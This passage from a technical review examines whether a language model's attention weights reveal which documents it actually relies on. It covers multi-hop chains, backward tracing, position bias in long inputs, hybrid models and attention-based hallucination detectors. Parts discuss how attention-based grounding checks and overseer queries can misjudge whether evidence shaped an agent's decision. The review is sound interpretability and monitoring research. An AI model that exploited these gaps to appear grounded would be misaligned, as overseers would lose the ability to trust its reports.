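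Distractors in retrieval cause a similar problem. In one test, Yu and Ha had a model pick out supporting sentences from up to eight candidates. Without their extra multiplier, supporting sentences received an average attention mass of 0.0129, distractors chosen to be difficult received 0.0136, and random distractors received 0.0194. The system still ranked a supporting sentence first about 84% of the time. It must have told the sentences apart mainly by their content, because ranking them by amount of attention would have favored the random distractors.

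In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) tested whether attention to a message predicts its effect on an agent. They gave 50 tasks to Qwen3.5-4B, along with a command-line tool that always returned an error. Once the model had failed at least five times and its output had become more uncertain than usual, they inserted a message and recorded how often the model gave up.

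| Inserted message | Words | Attention mass | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical notice, impersonal | 24 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Technical notice, first person | 30 | 0.30 | 12% |
| Reassurance, first person | 36 | 0.43 | 36% |
| Reassurance, impersonal | 42 | 0.47 | 14% |
| Reassurance, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.55 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention and had no effect. Santana and Vico think attention followed how surprising the words were. Length may be part of the explanation, because attention to the four readable messages rises with word count. But the scrambled message has the same words as the one that worked, so length can't explain the difference between those two.

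However, the experiment measured attention only in the last of the model's eight full-attention layers, averaged over heads. Another 24 layers pass information on as a running summary of the text. The experiment is good evidence against the simple check from the start of this report, but measuring a few well-chosen heads might have distinguished the two messages.

Some text attracts attention for reasons unrelated to evidence. Dangal and Shakya found that average attention fell steadily with distance and then levelled off, except at exactly 100 tokens. In a small Llama model, attention at that distance jumped to 3.7 times its level at five tokens, because the token at that distance was sometimes the first one, the attention sink.

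Dangal and Shakya increased OPT-1.3B's attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks by 16 to 24%. Its predictions improved slightly over short distances and got slightly worse over long ones. However, replacing prepositions made a later word less likely, and at 16 of 21 distances it harmed the prediction more than replacing the same number of content words. OPT-1.3B apparently needs what these positions contain but does not consistently benefit from attending to them more. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the lack of benefit at long distances is weaker evidence.

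A heat map of a late layer could show attention to the right evidence even though that attention no longer affects the answer. *METER* (2026), a test of how models reason about causes described in a text, includes an experiment that blocks attention between the evidence and the answer options in Qwen3-4B. Blocking it in early layers lowered accuracy considerably, while blocking it in late layers had no effect.

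### Needed but not attended

The chain task produces the opposite error. Suppose the context contains three records in this order, and the question asks for the value of A:

1. A leads to B.
2. B leads to C.
3. C has the value 7.

The model could answer by doing all three lookups at the answer position, layer by layer. It attends to record 1 and finds B, then to record 2 and finds C, then to record 3 and finds 7. Its attention at the answer position therefore covers all three records.

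But the model can also do part of the work before it reaches the answer position. While it processes record 3, an early layer can attend back to record 2 and add the information that B leads to C. The position of record 3 then effectively encodes that B leads to 7, so at the answer position the model needs to attend only to records 1 and 3. Record 2 was essential, but it received attention from record 3 rather than from the answer position.

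Allchin's models seem to differ in how much of the chain they resolve early. To test the consequences, Allchin trained small separate networks, called selectors, to choose three of the 32 blocks. The model then had to answer with the other blocks masked. Some selectors learned to imitate the model's attention at the answer position, and others learned from the records known to be needed, which Allchin calls the causal evidence set.

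| Model | Accuracy, selector trained on attention | Accuracy, selector trained on needed records |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 37% | 99% |
| Second | 98% | 100% |
| Third | 48% | 99% |
| Fourth | 93% | 99% |

Each figure is an average over three selectors, and single selectors trained on attention ranged from 36% to 98%. In the first model, they always kept the two ends of the chain and never the middle. All four models solved the task almost perfectly with the full context (a fifth never learned it), so nobody could have told from their accuracy which had trustworthy attention. On overwritten records, by contrast, both kinds of selector reached 93%. Keeping an outdated record does little harm when there is room for the current one too.

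Two further results support this explanation. When Allchin kept the eight most attended blocks instead of the top three, the worst model's accuracy fell from 41% to 26%, because the added blocks were distractors. When Allchin let the models read the full context normally and limited only what the answer position could attend to, three blocks were enough for 96 to 100% accuracy, because the content of the middle record had already moved elsewhere by the time the model answered.

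The chain task also shows a weakness in removal. If every record but the last is removed, the model often copies the only value left. A search for the records that are enough to preserve the answer would then select the last record alone, in most cases wrongly leaving out the rest of the chain. Removing one record at a time from the full context works better here, and changed the answer in 64 to 95% of examples, depending on the model.

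Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, found similar early processing in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model. One of their questions is where the author of *Princeps Pastorum* died. To answer it, the model must first identify the author as Pope John XXIII from a retrieved passage. It does this while processing the words "the author of Princeps Pastorum", when a few attention heads carry information from the pope's name in the passage to those words.

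To measure this, they calculated what share of a head's output came from each name, which takes value vectors into account as well as attention weights. In three-step questions, the second unnamed person or thing was among the five highest-scoring candidates 85.3% of the time when they read the heads at every word of the question, but only 52.3% when they read them at the last word alone. For the third unnamed person or thing in four-step questions, the figure fell from 85.0% to 36.2%.

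These heads matter to the answer. Switching off eight of the model's 1,152 heads lowered its accuracy on two-step questions from 40.1% to 19.7%, while switching off eight random heads from the same layers lowered it by at most 4 points. Switching off the first eight only at the words of the description still lowered accuracy by 13 points. A grounding check that measures attention only while the model writes its answer would miss this step, although the answer often depends on it.

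### Tracing attention backwards

Since the middle record does receive attention from somewhere, it should be possible to find it by following the weights back through the layers. Allchin's method for this, the backward trace, works as follows:

1. Give the answer position a score of 1 and every other position a score of 0.
2. Start with the last layer. For every position *i* and every position *j* it attends to, multiply the score of *i* by the attention weight from *i* to *j*, averaged over heads. If the product is higher than the current score of *j*, it becomes the new score of *j*.
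3. Repeat this for each earlier layer, down to the first.
4. Add up the scores of the tokens in each block.

With *r* for the scores and *A* for a layer's averaged weights, the second step is

```
r(j)  ←  max( r(j),  max over i of  r(i) · A(i, j) )
```

Suppose the attention weight from the answer to record 3 is 0.5 in a late layer, and the weight from record 3 to record 2 is 0.6 in an early one. Record 2 then gets a score of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, even if the answer's direct attention to it never exceeds 0.01.

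Like RIFT, the trace counts only the best path to each position. Keeping the three highest-scoring blocks gave 90 to 99% accuracy on chains, compared with 24 to 99% for attention rollout, which adds up all paths. Selectors trained on the trace reached 98 to 99%, nearly as accurate as those trained on the known evidence. The trace needs only one run per example.

Trace scores don't help with overwritten facts. The three blocks with the highest trace scores included an outdated record in 91 to 100% of examples, more often than direct attention did. The model did read those records, and no combination of attention weights shows that a later layer discarded the information.

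The trace also failed on chains in pretrained models. Allchin wrote two-record chains in ordinary sentences and kept the two records that each method ranked highest. For the questions the model could answer with everything visible, the table shows how often the two kept records were the ones it needed.

| Model | All heads combined | Backward trace | One selected head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1% | 1% | 39% |
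| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 7% | 65% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 6% | 10% | 71% |

Allchin used separate examples to choose the head in the last column, picking the one whose most attended record was most consistently part of the chain when the records were reordered. When the models could see only that head's two records, they answered 72 to 87% of the questions correctly, compared with 34 to 48% for all heads combined and 22 to 27% for two random records.

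This strongly supports the view that attention in the right heads shows use. The attention weights contained the information, but averaging had hidden it. The trace may have failed because it averages over heads in every layer. But even the selected heads missed one of the two records in 29 to 61% of cases, and the selection is easy to get wrong. For these three models, Allchin found the same head with removal tests as with the known evidence. In Qwen2.5 14B, the removal tests ranked a different head first, and it kept both records in only 13% of cases, compared with 47% for the head found with the known evidence.

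### Influence with little direct attention

An input may also have a large effect even when it receives little attention from the answer position. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to sort elliptic curves (a type of equation studied in number theory) by whether their rank is 0 or 1. The model reads 128 numbers for each curve, one for each whole number from 1 to 128, and is right more than 98% of the time. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others.

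Konda measured an input's causal importance by copying its internal vector from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve. The patching effect is the share of the difference between the two runs' outputs that this single change produced.

| Position | Attention weight | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.101 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 31 | below 0.01 | 0.034 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention, and position 11, which received the most attention, wasn't among the ten most important positions. The attention weights come from a single head, so another head may have attended to position 31.

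The patching results could also be partly wrong. A classical formula for estimating the rank gives the number at 11 about twice the weight of the number at 31, and Konda found that the neuron best at separating the two ranks follows this formula closely. It is therefore odd that patching showed 31 to matter so much more than 11. Attention did match the general pattern, since 198 of 200 first-layer heads across 50 trained models attended more to primes than to other positions.

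Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, found a similar gap in language models when they added irrelevant text. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. In five models, they stopped middle-layer heads at the answer position from attending to the irrelevant text, which raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. They then left attention unchanged and replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text, which reversed 41 to 90% of the drop in the logit.

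So most of the damage in the middle layers came from changes the irrelevant text had already made to other things these heads read or compute, rather than from the heads reading that text directly at the answer position. Direct attention still matters in some heads. On four other tasks, blocking attention to the irrelevant text in about ten selected heads recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy.

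### Weighing evidence

Many real questions depend on the balance of evidence across several documents. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, searched Pythia-410M, a small language model, for attention heads that respond to such a balance. Their prompts contained 200 symbols of two kinds, and changing the proportion shifted the model's preference between two answer words. They selected heads by their causal effect instead of their attention weights. Switching off a good set of heads had to remove the shift, and replacing the set's outputs with those from a prompt with the opposite proportion had to reproduce it.

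Switching off between 1 and 12 heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the shift, depending on the order of the symbols. Some of these heads also affect decisions about ordinary text. In one task, the model read 16 short reports on whether something was, for example, open or closed, and had to say whether more of them supported a given state than the alternative. Switching off eight heads chosen using only symbols lowered its accuracy from 77% by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads in the same layers. Li and colleagues point out that the selected heads might help the model produce a yes or no rather than weigh the reports.

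They also tested separately where the heads attend and what content they carry. In three of the four symbol orders, replacing only the content that representative heads carried reproduced most of the shift, with a match of 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is exact. Replacing only their attention weights gave 0.12 to 0.35. In the fourth order, replacing the weights gave a slightly better match than replacing the content (0.72 versus 0.61). So for most of these prompts, two inputs with opposite balances of evidence could produce similar heat maps and different answers.

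### When attention and need coincide

Attention is most reliable when one passage holds the answer and nothing else in the input resembles it, as with Allchin's unique records. It can also work for chains if the model has to follow them at the answer position. Allchin made the chain task harder by shuffling the records and adding two false chains. In the one model that learned this version, a selector trained on attention reached 97% accuracy, while one trained on the known evidence reached 99 to 100%. So whether attention can be trusted depends partly on what the model had to learn, which users of a finished model usually can't see.

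Much of the models' apparent preference for unneeded evidence came from the attention sink, a known fault that can be corrected by leaving out the first record. In the pretrained Qwen models, the first record in the context received the most attention in all 2,000 examples. When Allchin kept the two most attended records in the test with overwritten facts, the two Qwen models and Yi answered 37 to 70% of the questions they had previously got right. When he excluded the first record and kept the two most attended of the rest, they answered 92 to 95%.

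No selection of passages was enough for the models to do the counting task. Even when only the irrelevant records were masked, the models couldn't count the relevant ones, so the computation must have depended somehow on the rest of the context. It makes little sense to ask which passage the answer to such a question came from.

In ordinary text, the match also depends on which positions the attention comes from. Allchin used research papers with questions written by readers, and kept a quarter of each paper. When Allchin chose paragraphs by the attention they received from the rest of the paper, the model still correctly answered 32% of the questions it had got right with the full text, compared with 38% for random paragraphs. Choosing them by attention from the question raised this to 75%, close to the 83% for paragraphs that human annotators had marked as evidence.

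## Long inputs: where attention goes and what still affects the answer

An agent's input can be hundreds of pages long, far longer than the prompts in most of the tests described so far. At that length, a passage's position and the amount of text around it can change how much attention it receives and how much it affects the answer, even when its content stays the same.

### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of position by moving one passage through the input and keeping the rest the same. Each of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages.

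| Position of the passage with the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 | LongChat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| No passages supplied | 56.1 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Only the passage with the answer | 88.3 | 76.1 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the answer was near the start or end of the input and least accurate when it was in the middle. With the answer in the tenth passage, the model scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages, although it scored 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer. Some of its correct answers in the middle positions may have come from memory, so the figures may understate how often it failed to use the passage. Claude 1.3's accuracy varied by only 4.2 points between its best and worst positions,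 so the effect already differed a lot between models in 2023.

In a second test, the models had to find the random string paired with a given key in a list. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the correct pair was in the worst position. Stating the key before the list as well as after it made every model nearly perfect, probably because the models could then process the list with the key already in context. But the same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, so putting the question after the passages can't be the main reason for the U shape there.

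### Correcting attention for position

*Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar U-shaped pattern in the attention weights of Vicuna 7B, an open model. Documents near either end of the input had a higher average weight than those in the middle, even when the researchers shuffled the documents. They also examined questions that the model got wrong when the correct answer was in the tenth of 20 documents. In 74% of these cases, the document whose wording was closest to the model's answer was in the half that received more attention. Similar wording is only weak evidence that the model used a document, but the result is consistent with a model that relies on whichever documents are in favoured positions.

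Hsieh and colleagues assumed that a document's attention is roughly the sum of two parts:

```
attention on document d at position k  ≈  relevance(d)  +  bias(k)
```

To remove the bias, they put the same dummy document at each position in turn, measured the attention it received there, and subtracted that from the real document's attention. Suppose the first document has an average weight of 0.035 and one in the middle has 0.020. If the dummy gets 0.033 in the first position and 0.012 in the middle, the corrected values are 0.002 and 0.008, so the middle document now ranks higher.

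When the answer was in the middle of 20 documents, uncorrected attention ranked the right document among the top three 21% of the time, hardly better than the 15% expected by chance. Attention corrected for position bias did so 68% of the time. The weights did contain information about relevance, but position bias had hidden it. A grounding check that compared this model's average attention across documents would therefore have measured mostly their positions.

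Hsieh and colleagues also rescaled the attention weights to match the corrected values as the model answered, which raised accuracy for documents in the middle by 6 to 15 points. The method needs an extra run of the model for each position. They did not establish the root cause of the bias, and warned that a preference for the beginning or end might be useful in some tasks.

### Where the bias comes from

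Training data may be one cause of the loss in the middle. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the problem to training that fails to teach models that any position can hold crucial information. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on artificial questions that each depended on segments of about 128 tokens somewhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The retrained model largely overcame the problem.

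Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, produced the U shape by training small models from scratch on lists of 64 words. GPT-2 and Llama models trained to repeat the whole list in any order tended to start from the beginning, while those trained to repeat only the last few words did best with the end of the list. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy was U-shaped.

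The preference for the end matches what the second task rewards. The preference for the beginning is harder to explain, because the first task rewards every position equally. A recurrent network, which also reads left to right, showed this preference, but T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the models' attention sinks, the advantage of early words disappeared and recall of whole lists got worse, while recall of the last few words stayed the same. So the sinks that distort attention maps may also help a model use the start of its input.

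A design without sinks might still use its input unevenly. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) compared four designs in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* and found that sink strength and position bias varied independently. Their models had only about a million parameters, so this is weak evidence about large models.

### Position in newer models

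The bias is not always U-shaped. *HELMET* (2024), the collection of long-document tasks mentioned earlier, tests the effect of position in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start. A correction for position therefore has to start from measurements of the model in question.

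Position still affects accuracy in open models of moderate size. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) supplied 18 documents, two of which the model had to combine, and divided the input into thirds. On questions about Wikipedia articles, Ministral 8B was right 29.7% of the time with both needed documents in the first third and 18.7% with both in the middle third. With one in each, it was right 21.5% of the time, below the 24.2% average of the two, so the accuracy of an answer that combines several documents depends mostly on the worst-placed one. The distance between the two documents within a third hardly mattered.

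The researchers then told the models which two documents contained the answer. For documents in the last third, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, the instruction also shifted attention towards the named documents, mainly in the deep layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models had often overlooked the evidence rather than failed to combine it. But they acknowledge that the instruction also makes the task easier by cutting the number of candidates from 18 to 2.

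Position made less difference on questions about fictional events. When Qwen3 8B reasoned step by step before answering, it did as well with all 18 documents as with only the two it needed. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters. The strongest current models usually reason before answering, so they may well be less sensitive to position, but these experiments don't show by how much.

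### Steering attention to the middle

If passages in the middle have little effect because they get little attention, then raising their attention should help. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, tested this with a method called SEKA. It edits the key vectors of chosen tokens before the model computes its attention scores. In simplified form:

```
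new key  =  k  +  g · P · k
```

The matrix *P* picks out the part of a key that tends to change when a text becomes relevant to the question, and *g* sets the strength of the edit. To find *P*, Li and colleagues compared a text's keys when it appeared next to a relevant question with its keys when it appeared next to an irrelevant one. They edited only the heads where the difference was large.

Li and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which held the answer, and used SEKA to raise attention to roughly the 5th through the 25th. They did this without using any information about which passage was the right one. Accuracy for answers in the middle rose substantially, turning the trough in the accuracy curve into a peak. When they steered all 30 passages, the trough got slightly deeper instead. This makes sense if accuracy depends on a passage's attention relative to the others,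 since raising all of them leaves the middle at the same disadvantage. They could also flatten the curve without losing much accuracy at the ends by editing fewer heads.

An older method, PASTA, multiplies the attention weights of chosen text after the model has computed them. In the same test, it was mostly less accurate than the unsteered model, whether it targeted the middle of the input or all of it. On a task in which Qwen3 4B had to change pronouns in a text, SEKA raised the score from 90.5 to 93.3, but using a random *P* in every head lowered it to 37.0.

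The experiment is good evidence that position affects answers partly through attention. It also shows that more attention to a passage does not by itself make the model use it better, because PASTA raised attention too.

### Competition for attention

Apart from the effect of position, long inputs may be harder for a model to use because of their length alone or because they contain more text that resembles the evidence. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues for the second explanation. A token's share of attention is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a few high-scoring tokens outside the evidence can take more attention away from it than thousands of neutral tokens can.

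If a single evidence token scores 8 and 1,000 neutral tokens score 0, the evidence gets 2,981 / 3,981, or 0.75 of the attention, since e⁸ is about 2,981. Adding three rival tokens that also score 8 lowers its share to 2,981 / 12,924, or 0.23. Lowering it that far with neutral tokens instead would take about 8,900 more of them.

In this example, 32,000 tokens of neutral text would leave the evidence with only 0.09 of the attention. A higher score for the evidence reduces this effect, but it doesn't help against rivals that score just as high. If the evidence scores 12 instead of 8, it keeps 0.84 of the attention among 32,000 neutral tokens, but adding three rivals that also score 12 cuts its share to 0.24.

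In Liu's test, the context contains evidence in the form of a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to give the code. The rest of the context is either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of statements in the same form about other nouns, sometimes along with statements that give the river a different code. Liu measured the loss, which is how far the log-probability of the right code fell compared with a short context that contains only the evidence. Liu also recorded the attention mass on the evidence from the last token of the question, averaged over the eight heads that attended to the evidence most in the short context.

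In Qwen2.5 1.5B, 32,000 tokens of random numbers caused a negligible median loss of 0.004. 32,000 tokens of competing statements caused a loss of 4.76, which made the right code about 117 times less likely.

Across 126,473 trials on five models with up to 3 billion parameters, using contexts of at most 2,048 tokens, attention mass on the evidence (as the logarithm of its inverse) explained 35 to 58% of the variance in loss. The logarithm of context length explained 2 to 8%. In the two models with results for 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance and length explained 2 to 3%.

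In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This threshold differs between models, so a grounding check would need a separate cut-off for each one. When no other statement in the context gave the river a code, losses were small and attention explained only 2 to 10% of their variance. Attention therefore predicted the loss mainly when the context contradicted itself.

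As Liu describes the test, nothing in the context of those cases indicates which of the conflicting codes is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. In Allchin's overwritten records, by contrast, the last one counts. With two conflicting codes, an even split gives the right one a probability of one half, which is a loss of 0.69. The table compares the losses from such even splits with the average losses of Qwen2.5 1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

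| Rival codes for the river | Measured loss | Loss from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

About half of the loss was therefore unavoidable. A model that split both its attention and its answer evenly among the candidates would also show a strong correlation between attention and loss, without making a mistake. The result is still useful in practice because low attention on a source may signal a contradiction in the input.

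Liu did not intervene on the attention weights, and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal. The steering experiments provide some of the missing causal evidence, though on a different task.

### The dispute over masked filler

Du, Tian and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They put the facts of a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. They asked the model to solve the problem and, in separate runs, to recite the facts and the question word for word. With essays as filler, at a length of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

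To rule out distraction by the essays, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that no token could attend to it, but still counted its positions. The model could then attend only to the text of the short prompt, with the facts farther from the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on the exam problems and from 57.3% to 7.3% on a programming test. If length alone causes such losses, a model could fail to use evidence even when it has almost no other text to attend to.

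Liu repeated the masking on the same kind of exam problems with two other models and found that scores fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. But in the test with the secret codes, masking also lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Liu concludes that masking is not a fair substitute for irrelevant text. Masking creates long gaps between positions, which models never encounter in training, and these gaps may themselves lower accuracy.

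That objection is convincing when the model only has to look something up. The question is still open for problems that require reasoning, because Liu tested visible neutral text on exam problems only up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank space, a larger drop than one might expect from filler with no content.

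Du and colleagues also used blank space as filler. When they put 30,000 tokens of it before the facts, scores fell by up to 20 points, even though the facts were right next to the question. Larger models lost less. With blank space between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematical word problems and 1 point on exam problems.

### A disclosure the model can quote but does not use

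Looking up a code is an unusually simple way of using a document. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested whether a paragraph in a company's annual report affects a model's investment advice. For each of 12 US companies, they wrote a paragraph that disclosed a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They placed it in a condensed report and measured its influence:

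```
influence  =  Pr(sell | report with the disclosure)
            − average Pr(sell | report with a neutral paragraph in its place)
```

The average covers five neutral paragraphs. Liu and Liu then lengthened the input with accounting and legal text unrelated to the company. In separate runs on the same inputs, they asked the model directly about the disclosed risk. Their main model was the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5.

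| Input length in tokens | Influence on the sell probability, in points | Companies for which the model could state the disclosed facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 12 of 12 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 12 of 12 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 12 of 12 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 12 of 12 |

Inserting any paragraph shifts the output a little, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company for comparison. At 32,000 tokens and above, the risk disclosure had no more effect than the irrelevant ones. The model could still state the amounts when asked, but they no longer changed its advice.

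More of the influence remained in larger models. In the 27-billion-parameter version, it fell from 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens to 3.4 at 128,000, still clearly above zero. The commercial model Qwen3.8-Max estimated how likely the company was to default, and the disclosure raised that estimate by 6.1 points in the short input and 3.2 in the longest. With only 12 companies, this decline could be due to chance.

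Liu and Liu also wrote seven versions of each disclosure, ranging in severity from nearly harmless to near bankruptcy. At 2,000 tokens, the 9-billion-parameter model's sell probability differed by 23 points between the mildest and most severe versions. At 128,000 tokens, it differed by only 4 points, so severity hardly affected the model's advice. The model still put 79% of pairs in the right order of severity, compared with 93% at 2,000 tokens.

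In an input of 8,000 tokens, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made no measurable difference to its influence. But when the distance stayed at 1,000 tokens and the input grew from 8,000 to 32,000, the influence fell by 0.8 points. These results differ from the position effects in question answering and suggest that the total amount of text matters here, rather than where the evidence is.

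### Two routes to the judgment

Qwen3.5 is a hybrid model, which means that only some of its layers use ordinary attention. The others keep a running summary, a table of numbers whose size stays fixed however long the input is. Many recent models are built this way. In Kimi K3, a large open model, 69 of the 93 layers keep such a summary, according to Rizwan and colleagues. They give a typical rule for updating it:

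```
S_t  =  decay · S_(t−1)  +  k_t · v_tᵀ
```

At each new token, the model multiplies the summary *S* by a factor between 0 and 1 that it computes from the input, so older content fades. It then adds the product of the new token's key and value vectors. To read from *S* at a later token, the model multiplies it by that token's query vector. No step produces a weight for each earlier token, so an attention map can't show what reaches the answer through *S*.

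Liu and Liu intervened on both routes. They first found the heads that attended most selectively to the disclosure when the model made its decision, and blocked their access to it. This did not change the decision, so other heads could replace anything the selective heads had carried. When they blocked every head's access, the disclosure lost 44 to 48% of its influence, after correction for the effect of blocking a neutral paragraph in the same place.

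The researchers tested the running summary by processing one report with the disclosure and a neutral one without it, then swapping the summaries before the model read the rest of the text. With the neutral report's summary in place, the disclosure lost about two thirds of its influence, although the attention layers could still read it. In the reverse swap, the summary alone recreated 44% of the disclosure's influence in the neutral report.

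The shares add up to more than 100% because each route affects the other while the model reads. Swapping summaries between two neutral reports also shifted the output, by about a third as much as the real removal, though in no consistent direction. So the exact shares are uncertain, but it is fairly clear that both routes matter.

An earlier study of hybrid models found a much stricter division of labour between attention and the other layers. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a fact in irrelevant text and switched off attention in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba-Mini 1.6. Without attention, none of the three models ever found the fact, even when the prompt contained the text and the question twice. Jamba's retrieval was nearly perfect with only about 15% of its attention heads left on.

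They also changed what the smaller RecurrentGemma model could attend to while writing its answer. Hiding only the fact lowered its score from 50.3% to 3.7%. Hiding everything except the fact raised its score from 50.3% to 85.7%, which is direct evidence that other text competes with the fact for attention.

The two studies are compatible if the running summary keeps the gist of a text but not its exact wording. A summary that reflects a serious debt problem could push a model towards selling without containing the amount of the debt. To state the amount, the model has to use attention to retrieve it from the text. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the studies used different models and nobody has run both tests on the same one.

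### Which restatement restores the effect

Liu and Liu tried several ways to make the disclosure affect the decision again at 128,000 tokens. In the one that worked, they asked the model what the report said about the risk in question, including amounts and current status. They then placed its answer directly before the request for advice and left the full report in the input. The disclosure's influence rose from 0.4 to 8.5 points, and results for all 12 companies moved in the expected direction. The method worked equally well when the researchers wrote the restatement themselves.

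Copying the original paragraph word for word to the same place added only 1.3 points, which is within noise. Summarising the input piece by piece and deciding from the notes added nothing at any length, because the disclosure was almost always missing from the notes. In Qwen3.8-Max, more reasoning before the answer did not restore the influence at 128,000 tokens either.

Recitation worked better for Du and colleagues, who had the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt without the long input. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. Liu and Liu kept the long input, which may explain why repeating the text hardly helped in their case.

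At 2,000 tokens, the successful restatement raised the influence from 3.2 to 12.6 points, probably because a question about one specific risk makes that risk look important. The restatement therefore does more than restore the original behaviour, and the larger influence isn't necessarily more accurate. The method also depends on someone knowing in advance which risk to ask about.

### Looking up a fact and weighing it

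Liu found that adding neutral text does not make answers worse, while Liu and Liu found that unrelated text can entirely remove a disclosure's influence. Both results can hold because the studies measured different things. The question about the river's code names the fact needed to answer it, so its query vectors can match one statement among thousands of tokens, whereas a request for investment advice does not refer to any particular paragraph. When Liu and Liu named the risk in a direct question, their model found it at every length, as Liu's results would predict.

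The added text also differed, since pages of accounting and legal prose resemble evidence that matters to an investor much more than random numbers resemble a secret code. Competition might therefore explain part of both results. Liu and Liu tested this by filling the input with other companies' risk disclosures. In Qwen3.8-Max, the influence at 2,000 tokens fell from 5.5 to 3.7 points, but the 9-billion-parameter model showed no such difference, so the evidence is mixed. The running summary can't be the whole explanation either, because the influence also disappeared in Llama 3.1 8B, which has only ordinary attention layers.

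When the disclosure lost influence in full-length inputs, the selective heads' attention to it also fell, to a few percent of its strength in short inputs. A check on these heads would have given the right warning, even though blocking them had changed nothing, but only if it measured their attention while the model was making its decision. When asked about the risk directly, the same model could still find the disclosure in the same input and state its contents. If an overseer asks an agent to point to the relevant clause and sees it attend to the right place, this shows that the agent can find the clause, but not that the clause affected the decision.

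## What attention-based hallucination detectors measure

The checks described so far compared attention with the effect of changing the input or with passages known to hold the evidence. Other researchers train classifiers on attention weights to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the supplied documents contradict or do not support. Annotators label answers as supported or unsupported, and the classifier learns which attention patterns go with each label. Developers often describe the result as a measure of how much the model relied on its documents, although the labels record only whether the documents support the answer.

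### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the hypothesis that hallucination is related to how much a model attends to its input compared with its own words. For each head and each token of the answer, they calculated a lookback ratio:

```
A(context)      =  average attention weight per token of the prompt
A(new)          =  average attention weight per token of the answer so far
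lookback ratio  =  A(context) / ( A(context) + A(new) )
```

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.1 to the 50 tokens written so far. The average weights per token are 0.0009 and 0.002, so the ratio, which is the prompt's average divided by the sum of the two, is 0.31. But if 0.6 of the weight is on the prompt's first token, the attention sink, the rest of the prompt gets only 0.3. Without the sink, the ratio would be about 0.13. A head's ratio can therefore rise because the head has become inactive and shifted its weight to the sink, even if it puts no more weight on the documents than before.

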